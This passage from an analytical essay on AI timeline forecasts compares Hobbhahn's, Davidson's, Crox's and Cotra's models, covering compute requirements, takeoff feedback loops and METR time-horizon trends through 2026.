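Hobbhahn also thought Cotra penalized small compute requirements too severely, because he found it possible, though unlikely, that a model like GPT-5 could be transformative. In his aggressive version, he put about 15% of the probability before 2025, on the hypothesis that one more order of magnitude of scale and some engineering would be enough. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and it did not transform the economy. This counts against the hypothesis but does not refute the 15%, which was the probability that somebody could train a transformative model, whether or not anybody did.

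### How much each change contributes

Hobbhahn reported only the combined effect of his changes. The simplified version of the spreadsheet used above for the superforecasters' inputs gives a rough breakdown, assuming that Hobbhahn kept Cotra's starting values, spending growth and caps on algorithmic gains.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year in which the medium horizon median becomes affordable |
|---|---|
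| None | 2045 |
| Compute prices halve every 2.8 years | 2046 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 1.3 years | 2045 |
| Model needs a third of the brain's FLOP per second | 2038 |
| Smaller model and faster algorithms | 2036 |
| All three | 2036 |

The smaller model accounts for most of the shift to 2036. Faster algorithmic progress alone does not move the median, because on Cotra's inputs the gains reach their cap by 2045 regardless. With a smaller model, the training run becomes affordable before the gains reach the cap, and the faster rate then brings the median forward by about two years. Hobbhahn's slower hardware progress delays it by only a few months.

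The new weights barely affect the best guess median. In both Cotra's version and Hobbhahn's, the three anchors with the lowest requirements (lifetime, short horizon and genome) have a combined weight of 35%, so the median stays within the medium horizon anchor. The extra weight on the lifetime and short horizon anchors matters more for the chance of early arrival. In the aggressive version, those two anchors have a combined weight of 56%, which brings the median forward.

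If the amount of training data did not shrink with the model, the last date in the table would be 2040 instead of 2036. Cotra's 2022 correction to the price of compute would move the date about two years earlier. Neither adjustment would return the date to anywhere near the 2050s.

The simplified version explains nine of the sixteen years between the two medians. Much of the rest probably comes from the slow growth in Cotra's model after the mid-2040s, because her median falls in this period while Hobbhahn's falls well before it. The superforecasters assumed a rate of algorithmic progress similar to Hobbhahn's but ended up far from him because they kept the larger requirement and expected much slower growth in spending.

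### Fixed rates and a later personal view

Hobbhahn thought his re-runs were overconfident because the model uses a single value for each halving time. He would have preferred distributions that change over time. Uncertainty about the rates adds mostly late dates. With all three of his changes in the simplified version, a halving time of one year for algorithms gives 2035, about a year earlier than the halving time he used, while three years gives 2041, about five years later.

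This is one reason his personal median was 2041, five years later than the median in his best-guess re-run. He also wanted to allow for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and surprises he could not foresee, and he found arguments for both very short and much longer timelines convincing. He advised readers to ignore the exact weights in this version and look only at the resulting curve.

The advice is sound, because the inputs in his table do not explain the five-year delay. The slower hardware and somewhat larger model add only a year or two, and the extra weight on the short horizon anchor makes the forecast earlier. Most of the delay must come from settings the table does not list. His personal forecast is also only slightly wider than the best guess version, although he describes it as "much more uncertain". Its probability rises from 10% to 75% over 30 years, compared with 27 in the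 best guess version.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model does treat the growth rates as uncertain. It drops the biological anchors and estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's size and training data relate to its measured accuracy at predicting text. A sample run in the model's code, *timelines-direct-approach*, gives a 10% probability by 2026, a median of 2036, 69% by 2050 and 79% by 2100.

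Epoch AI's model has the same median as Hobbhahn's, but its upper percentiles fall much later. His best guess reaches 75% in 2052, while Epoch AI's curve is at 69% in 2050 and only 79% in 2100. He expected uncertain rates to produce this kind of difference, though the two models also estimate the requirement differently. The models are not fully independent, since several Epoch AI researchers had commented on his draft.

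### The December 2023 note

In December 2023 Hobbhahn added that his median was now 2030 or earlier and that even his aggressive version seemed too conservative. He stood by most of his disagreements with Cotra but withdrew the one that had made his date later, his argument that hardware progress would be slow. He had based it on chips' speed at 32-bit arithmetic, but developers mostly train with shorter numbers and on tensor cores, the parts of a chip built for multiplying matrices. By that measure, he found that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law. After this correction, the hardware and algorithmic inputs may both count the cheaper FLOP from better chips, so the algorithmic input also needs checking.

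Hobbhahn did not get the new date by running the model again, and it may not refer to the same event as 2036. In an earlier addition to the post, he had put his median for AGI at 2030 or earlier. He was "mostly confused" about TAI because he held conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy. By the end of 2023, he also saw a substantial chance, which he did not quantify, that an AI able to automate most current jobs would appear before 2026, but none did.

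He attributed much of the change to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers who had influenced Cotra. Hobbhahn had moved towards earlier dates several times after hearing Kokotajlo's arguments, and thought that events so far had matched Kokotajlo's predictions better than his own. A good record is a sensible reason to trust someone's judgement, but Hobbhahn's repeated moves towards earlier dates raise the same doubt as Cotra's conversations with people who expected TAI early.

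## Adding feedback from AI to AI research: Davidson's model and its 2025 update

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, directly modelled how progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, a feedback that Hobbhahn could only approximate. His median date for AI that can do all cognitive work is 2043, and he puts the median of Cotra's model at 2053. In 2025 John Crox gave Davidson's model newer inputs and got a date around 2030.

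Davidson forecasts AGI, which he defines as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority. AI could therefore meet the definition even if nobody used it for these tasks.

Davidson took the training requirement from Cotra's distribution, with two adjustments. AGI is a higher bar than her TAI, so he assumed it needs ten times as much compute. He also cut from 10% to 4% the probability that training would take more compute than evolution did.

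### The effective FLOP gap

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't affect the forecast until a developer can afford to train TAI. Davidson added lower thresholds, at which AI can do part of the economy's cognitive work. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks to that needed for AI that can do 20% of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI at the 20% threshold could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

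Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP for all tasks and 10³² FLOP for 20% of them, using 2020 algorithms. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

The evidence for this number is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of human brains gives about two orders of magnitude. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly five more IQ points. By a bold extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, and a model ten times larger would take about a hundred times as much compute to train. If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks over short horizons but needs long horizons for the rest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

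*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments by an expert reviewer, calls the gap probably the model's most important input and objects to how Davidson chose it. The reviewer argues that the range of human ability within one field, such as Go, is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest paid task and the hardest. The reviewer also points out that several of the comparisons give only a minimum. If one puts the gap at two or more orders of magnitude and another at four or more, the gap must be at least four, but averaging them gives three. This criticism is right, and it suggests a wider gap than Davidson's.

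A wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner in this model if the requirement for AGI stays the same, because AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and has longer to help with the rest. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his summary of the report, Davidson estimated that if the time from 20% to 100% is two years shorter, AGI arrives three years later.

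### From automation to faster research

The effective compute of the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute in Davidson's model is the product of several factors, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Following Carl Shulman's suggestion, Davidson calculated progress in hardware and algorithms from research spending. He estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For algorithms, each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of quality.

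Investment starts to grow faster once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Davidson calls this moment "wake-up", because companies and governments then see what advanced AI would be worth. At first, FLOP per dollar and worldwide spending on compute each double about every three years after wake-up, and the quality of algorithms doubles every 2.2 years:

1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2.2 ≈ 1.1 doublings per year

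Cotra's inputs give almost the same total. Training runs in Davidson's model grow faster than this for a few years because developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. Spending on the largest run can also keep doubling until it reaches about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion, whereas Cotra caps it at about $200 billion.

The other source of acceleration is AI itself. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a field of research. People then move to the other half and get through twice as much of each remaining task, which doubles the field's output as long as AI keeps pace on its own half. Companies can also run so many copies that AI does far more of its tasks than people ever did. This helps less, because the tasks that still need people hold the rest back. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, it multiplies output by a factor between

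1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number, and the further it is below zero, the stronger the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, depending on how much compute is available to run the AI workers.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions of this general kind, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and how many tasks AI can do at that level. From this it calculates how much research gets done and how large the economy is. The results determine the hardware, algorithms and spending of the next step.

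Some tasks need machinery that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's wild guess was that unlimited AGI without more machinery would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but make the economy only about six times larger. In software research, the limiting resource is compute for experiments.

He ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges he found plausible. The table gives the median doubling times, in years, at different distances from full automation.

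| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP per dollar | Quality of algorithms | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Hardware and algorithms speed up only slightly between ten and five years before full automation. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years, so slow progress today would be compatible with very rapid progress later. World output probably grows too fast in the model, as Davidson acknowledged, because the model assumes that people use AI for a task as soon as it is capable. With his best-guess inputs, AI takes about five years to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, compared with about twelve if it does not help with its own development. The median of the 10,000 runs is about three years.

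### What the feedback does to the date

The results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives median dates of late 2036 for wake-up, 2038 for AI that can automate 20% of tasks and 2043 for full automation. The probability of full automation is 10% by 2029, 80% by 2070 and 89% before 2100. Cotra's model gives a 78% probability of TAI before 2100. About half of that difference could come from Davidson giving a smaller probability to requirements beyond the evolution anchor, rather than from feedback.

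He also compared the two models at single values of the compute requirement.

| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson estimated that the help AI gives before AGI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending by about two. Other features of the model make the date later, so the difference in the middle row is six years, not eight. He gives the difference in the last row as eight years, but the dates are twelve years apart, so one of the figures must be wrong.

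The forecast depends about as much on the compute requirement as on the feedback. When Davidson ran the model with a lower distribution for that requirement, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033, about as large a shift as he got from replacing Cotra's growth rates.

People quote other dates for the same model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045, presumably from a different run. The interactive version that accompanies Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* gives about 2040 with its best-guess settings. The earlier date probably reflects the option of training a smaller model and using more compute when running it, which Davidson thought could bring the date forward by about five years. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model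 30 times larger. By the time anyone can train AGI, there will be a great deal of compute for running AI systems, so Davidson thought this method could reduce the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude.

None of these shifts should be subtracted from Cotra's 2022 median of 2040, which already reflected an informal version of the feedback argument.

### Crox's inputs

Investment in AI rose steeply soon after Davidson published his report, more than a decade before his median date for wake-up. Crox's update changed two things. The first was the growth rate of effective compute, which was about 2.5-fold a year in the original interactive model. Epoch AI had since found that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together give growth of about twelvefold a year.

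Crox also lowered the training requirement for full automation from Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, a reduction of nearly four orders of magnitude. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson's central estimates imply six orders of magnitude between AI that can do about 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Crox calculated the new requirement by starting from 2.5%.

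| Inputs | Year of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement, from current automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone moves the date five or six years earlier, and the lower requirement alone moves it eight years earlier. Together they move it only about eleven years earlier, because each order of magnitude cut from the requirement saves less time when compute grows faster.

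The headline date of about 2030 is the mean over a set of scenarios, which the next table describes.

| Scenario | Research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | Gap from about 1% to 100% | Later growth in compute and algorithms | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders of magnitude | Modest slowdown | 2027–2028 |
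| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders of magnitude | Serious slowdown | 2035 |

The date of full automation depends more on the width of the gap than on the estimate of current automation, although that estimate looks like the weakest input. If the six orders of magnitude are spread evenly over each doubling of the automated share, raising the estimate from 2.5% to 5% reduces the requirement about tenfold, which brings the date forward by about one year at twelvefold growth a year. Davidson expected the step from 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least as large as the step from 20% to 100%, although his model makes it only half as large. If both steps are four orders of magnitude, the total is eight, as in Crox's conservative scenario, and full automation comes about two years later even without a slowdown.

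Feedback has little effect on Crox's dates. If effective compute starts at 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024 and grows twelvefold a year, it reaches 2 × 10³² FLOP after about 4.9 years, at the end of 2029. The full model gives a date only about a year earlier than this simple extrapolation. In Davidson's version, help from AI before AGI saved about six years, because progress was slow enough to give AI many years to help.

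For the three scenarios, Crox projected compute and algorithms in a separate spreadsheet instead of using the model's feedback loops. He ignored AI's help with research until shortly before full automation, then added the speed-up by hand. He justified this by arguing that, in the model, AI systems contribute little to progress until about a year before AGI. The range from 2026 to 2035 therefore mostly reflects different views on growth and on how much further AI must improve.

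Money could also slow the growth. Crox thought that physical compute could keep up its pace only until about 2030, after which a single company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the next generation of data centres. A commenter apparently questioned whether he had underestimated these costs. He agreed that he probably had, noting that training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. The cost of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to what a developer has to pay to get there. Crox conceded that his model could not really show that the required growth was affordable.

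### Thresholds for the first tasks

A critic who examined the code of Davidson's model found that making the hardest tasks harder can make the easiest ones easier. Davidson sets T, the requirement for all tasks, and G, the gap, and the code derives every other threshold from them. AI can do 20% of tasks at T / G, and 5% at T / G^(9.5/7).

Suppose a forecaster thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times as much compute as Davidson estimated, perhaps because they require long training by trial and error, but keeps Davidson's estimate for the first 20% of tasks. T rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and G from 10⁴ to 10⁷, so the 20% threshold stays at 10³². But the 5% threshold falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, so wake-up, and the rise in investment that comes with it, happens about two and a half years earlier.

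Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% threshold, they are probably also more bunched together below it. By the same reasoning, tasks that are more spread out above it should be more spread out below it. This makes sense for a forecaster who has come to think that tasks vary more in difficulty across the board, but not for one who has reason to expect more variation only among the hardest tasks.

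The critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20% no longer depend on the gap, then tested both versions on another case. In this case, 20% automation needs about as much compute as before, but a clever trick then takes AI almost immediately to 100%. This brings AGI forward by a little over a year in the original version and by 3.4 years in the rewritten one. The difference of about two years is small compared with Davidson's uncertainty about the requirement, so the flaw affects the order of events more than the median.

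The critic also doubted Davidson's general claim that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI when the requirement is fixed. The gap and the strength of bottlenecks are separate inputs in the model, but the same discovery might change both. If hard tasks turn out to resist automation, researchers will probably also find it harder to make up for a shortage of human work with more AI work. When the critic widened the gap, strengthened the bottleneck and removed the option of longer thinking, AGI came later.

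### Bottlenecks and delays

For the stronger bottleneck, the critic changed ρ from −0.5 to −1.25, which lowers the exponent in Davidson's formula from 3 to 1.8. The table shows how many times more research gets done at each level of automation.

| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum gain, ρ = −0.5 | Maximum gain, ρ = −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
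| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 12 |

The bottleneck hardly matters while AI does few of the tasks, but when AI does 75% of them, it reduces the largest possible gain by a factor of five. Davidson's case for a fast finish depends on these later stages, for which there is the least evidence. Economists often object that the tasks AI still cannot do will limit the gains from automating the rest. Davidson used to give this objection more weight, but came to think that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would soon lead to AI that can do the remaining 10%. In the formula, automating 90% of research tasks makes output at least ten times larger, however strong the bottleneck. This reply is good if more research of the same kind is enough to automate the remaining tasks, but weaker if they require something research cannot speed up, such as data that take years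 to collect. The model leaves out data.

The model also leaves out the delay between developing an AI system and using it. Davidson expected such delays to be short in AI research, where companies do not have to persuade customers or satisfy many regulators. The reviewer was more concerned about them, because runaway growth requires the delay between a discovery and its use to shrink towards zero. If reorganising a laboratory always takes at least a few months, progress cannot keep doubling in ever shorter periods. Davidson allowed for such delays in his personal forecast by lengthening the period from 20% to 100% automation by about 30%.

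A later model of the same kind, *GATE* (2025), includes some of these frictions. Companies in the model pay adjustment costs when they expand their stock of chips or other capital, so production cannot jump as soon as AI makes expansion profitable. Users can also vary how strongly AI and human work depend on each other.

### Dependence on Cotra's requirement

The feedback begins only once AI can do some share of the work, and Davidson's thresholds for this depend on Cotra's estimates. Anyone who rejects her comparison with the brain therefore has little reason to accept 2043. The reviewer did not trust the comparison, and would not have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections. In that case, new ways of using existing models, such as prompting a language model to reason step by step, might lead to AGI within a few years. Davidson's model cannot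 represent such a sudden gain well, because it treats every improvement in algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute needed.

The reviewer gave transformers as an example of what this assumption can miss. Researchers had found that transformers improve faster with compute than the older networks they replaced, so their advantage grows with the size of the training run. From this comparison, the reviewer calculated that an estimate made at about 10²⁴ FLOP would understate the benefit at 10³⁶ FLOP by a factor of about 150. One such discovery would bring AGI more than two orders of magnitude closer in compute, and several might still be to come. These discoveries would help most if AGI needs a great deal of compute, so they would reduce the chance that it arrives very late.

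Crox kept the gap between Davidson's thresholds but set their position from what existing systems could do, not from a comparison with the brain. His requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP lies between Cotra's short and medium horizon medians, though he did not choose it for that reason. This method exposes the forecast to a different error, because Davidson derived the width of the gap partly from brains and IQ, and Crox applied it to a share of research that nobody had measured.

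### Whether AI already speeds up research

Crox supported his 2.5% estimate with tests by METR. In July 2024, METR found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do tasks at about the level of a fairly good researcher working for half an hour. In a later test of research engineering, the best systems scored about as well as human researchers given roughly four hours. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work but expected the first large gains to come from software engineering.

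These results show that AI could do useful research tasks, but they don't show what share of the work it could take over. The tests use tasks that have a clear description and a score, while a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. The 12-hour estimate that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same limitation, even though the tasks are much longer.

Even if the 2.5% estimate is correct, it implies very little acceleration. By Davidson's formula, automating 2.5% of tasks raises research output by 3% to 8%. That effect is too small to detect in data on algorithmic progress, because published estimates of the rate differ by far more. To double research output, AI would have to automate about 21% to 50% of tasks. The pace of progress would still less than double, because twice as many researchers working in parallel do not make discoveries twice as fast.

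In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 10% of AI research by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. At 20%, output should be 25% to 95% higher than without AI. A company could check this, but it would have to measure how much sooner its projects succeed, because AI could write far more code while researchers still waited for the same experiments.

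Such a speed-up could still be temporary. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a quantity called r must be greater than 1 for progress to keep accelerating once AI does the research. In simple terms, r is the number of times algorithms double in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. It depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much researchers get in each other's way. Davidson's figure of 1.25 for software is an estimate of roughly the same quantity.

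Suppose the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run grows in proportion to the quality of the algorithms. Each doubling of quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r at 1.25, every doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until the algorithms approach some physical limit. With r at 0.8, every doubling takes about 19% longer, and the acceleration dies out. A modest error in Davidson's estimate would therefore decide whether the loop sustains itself.

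Estimating r from past progress requires knowing how fast research effort grew. Crox kept r at 1.25, and so had to assume that effort grew 2.4-fold a year to match the threefold yearly gain in algorithms that Epoch AI had measured (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). If effort actually grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same gain would imply an r of about 2.7 and a far stronger feedback loop.

The calculation also assumes that more AI researchers can make progress with the same chips. Forecasters disagree most about this assumption. According to *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, the most important unknown in its model of this situation cannot yet be measured and has no historical analogue. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's intuitions about it differ greatly from those of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One reason for pessimism is that researchers may need larger experiments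 as the best models grow. One reason for optimism, which the reviewer of Davidson's report suggested, is that researchers can often predict how a new design will perform at full size from training runs that use orders of magnitude less compute.

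## From brain compute to measured task length: Cotra's later forecasts and the AI Futures model

Crox based the training requirement on what existing AI systems could do, and Cotra had been moving in the same direction since 2023. She now forecasts mainly from the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. The AI Futures Project has built a full model on the same evidence. The model uses effective compute, as the older models did, but does not use the brain to estimate how much is enough.

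### The 2023 conversation

In *AI Timelines*, a written conversation from 2023, Cotra compared her forecast with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Their median estimates of the time until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs were four years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Cotra's median was therefore about 2036, four years earlier than her 2022 median for transformative AI. Her bar in 2022 was automating AI research, which is easier than replacing nearly all remote workers, so her forecast had probably moved by more than four years.

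Cotra had largely stopped choosing between anchors. She now saw a language model trained over short horizons, plus a good deal of tinkering, as the default route to TAI, whereas in 2020 it had been one possibility among several. She thought the right question was how many more jumps like those between successive GPT models reaching TAI would take.

Cotra gave several reasons for expecting this to take longer than four years. Language models were still poor at learning new things from their prompts, and they behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Useful products had also come late, and those available in 2023 were roughly what she had pictured for 2021. She thought developers could work around these problems, but only with larger models or more engineering. When the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, doubt on any point mostly makes the estimated date later.

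Her forecast also depended on spending. She expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers by then. After that, she expected compute to grow more slowly, because developers would need more data centres, chip factories and chip-making machines.

Kokotajlo's estimate of the training requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than hers. He had lost much of his earlier confidence in the comparison with the brain, and he expected long tasks to make up only a small part of training. As an illustration, he suggested 100 trillion short predictions and at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If a short prediction covers one second, each part takes 10¹⁴ seconds of subjective time, and the average per data point is

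(10¹⁴ + 10¹⁴) / (10¹⁴ + 10⁸) ≈ 2 seconds

By Cotra's 2020 definition, this model's effective horizon length is two seconds, although it was trained on tasks that last twelve days. Her medium horizon anchor had a median of nine hours.

Erdil's date was much later because he was unsure whether to trust models like Davidson's, not because he used different inputs. He gave a 50% chance that such a model would turn out to include all or most of what matters, and said he would agree with Cotra if he trusted these models fully. If they were badly wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take a long time.

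Cotra and colleagues also estimated how their forecasts would change if they saw events unfold as in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote, in which AI progresses quickly to superintelligence in 2026. At the outset, Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. At a later stage of the scenario, millions of people treat an AI system as a co-worker, and researchers at AI companies reportedly get twice as much done. Seeing this would have raised Cotra's probability to 75%, but Erdil's only to 30%.

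### Faster progress on tasks of a few hours

By early 2025 Cotra's timelines had shortened substantially. Around the time of the conversation she had started to fund new tests of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), with tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours. She had expected AI to master these tests in two to three years, but it now seemed likely to take 12 to 18 months.

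Cotra gave no new median, but said her view was close to that of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and perhaps slightly slower. Greenblatt had put his own forecast at about the geometric mean of her 2023 forecast (13 years) and Kokotajlo's (4 years). That is about 7 years, which suggests a date in the early 2030s.

One of her examples was Cybench, a set of computer security problems. A commenter objected that the models in a recent evaluation had failed every attempt at almost all the problems that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that a typical specialist might need hours. Neither had data on typical specialists, so the same result could support a horizon of either 40 minutes or several hours.

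Other evidence made Cotra more cautious. She had expected an AI assistant that could book flights and shop for simple goods to arrive before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, but it had not. From what she had heard, AI made people 5% to 30% more productive, and a jump to ten times the productivity within a couple of years seemed aggressive to her. She wrote that if such assistants had arrived as well, her timelines would have matched those of Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was still 2027.

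### METR's time horizon

METR measures task length by the time a skilled person needs, however long the AI system itself takes. It gives a system many tasks of different lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

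A METR time horizon measures what a finished system can do, so it differs from the effective horizon length in Cotra's 2020 model, which describes training and doubles the compute required when it doubles. Kokotajlo's imagined model, trained with an average horizon of two seconds, might complete tasks that take days. Such a gap can easily arise in software, because a programming task may take a person all day while automatic tests can check each part of it within minutes.

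The last fairly usable estimate, from February 2026, is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In May, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

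The trend is clearer than the latest values. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since, an eightfold increase each year. He also lists several reasons to interpret this trend cautiously. The tasks are cleanly specified problems in software, security and machine learning, which AI companies have worked hardest on. The people METR times have never seen the code, and an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long.

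If that were true of every task, all the horizons would be ten times too long. But a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, so correcting for it would delay a forecast by about 13 months at the recent pace.

Reliability is a more serious problem. Wiblin attributes to METR a rule of thumb that a system always succeeds at about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only about three hours, and a company that wanted to dismiss its human staff would need a success rate much closer to 99%. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 16 hours, a logistic curve through both points gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, though METR's data are least precise at the ends of the curve.

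### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the trend since 2019 continued, it would reach slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and she gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

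Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had given her some reason for restraint, because she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. But she had underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, expecting about $17 billion by December when the reported figure was $30.5 billion.

She also gave probabilities for more extreme events by the end of 2026.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research and development | 10% |
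| AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in any field, at similar cost and speed | 5% |
| AI that could survive and keep growing if all humans died | 2.5% |
| AI that no human controls and that even the US military could not stop | 0.5% |

Near-full automation meant that if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra pictured people setting broad goals while thousands of AI agents ran the experiments. She thought that if the company had fired its technical staff in January, progress would basically have stopped.

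The main path Cotra saw to AI surpassing every expert began with the automation of AI research in mid-2026. She gave automating AI research a 10% chance and surpassing every expert half that, 5%, so she considered it quite plausible that AI would go from the first to the second within months.

In March Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. The time horizon had reached about 12 hours in February with Opus 4.6, and she now guessed that it would pass 100 hours by December. That requires about three doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months, somewhat faster than even the recent trend.

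One reason for her guess was that long projects can be divided up. In a month of work on an online shop, one person can build the payment page while another builds the stock list. But several people cannot usefully share the hour it takes to fix one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. Cotra suspected that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

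If so, AI systems that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing and others doing the work. A colleague of Cotra's proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, because adding people shortens a year-long project far more than an hour-long one. Time horizons based on one person's working time could then suddenly grow much faster, and would be a weaker measure of task difficulty.

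Cotra did not expect this to work completely. Dividing a six-month project so well that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. AI still seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity. She kept her 10% probability of near-full automation in 2026, which other forecasters had told her was rather high. She thought it much more likely to come in the next three or five years, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

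### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later 2026 post, Cotra replaced the single event of "full automation" with three milestones. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make some progress without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed the field up. Harvests would collapse without tractors and other machines, but farming has not reached even adequacy because it would produce nothing without people.

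Cotra doubted that AI research had reached adequacy, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that it had. She thought AI agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. These guesses put parity at about 2030. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a second-hand summary of Greenblatt's forecasts, also gives early 2030 as her date for parity.

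Cotra does not seem to have published a new median for transformative AI itself. Parity in AI research is the closest substitute, because it is close to her 2022 threshold for TAI and she expects it to accelerate progress massively. By that measure, her date has moved from 2040 to about 2030. The comparison is rough because she gave the newer dates as best guesses, without probabilities for earlier or later arrival. She also warned that when timelines are only a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median.

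### The AI Futures model

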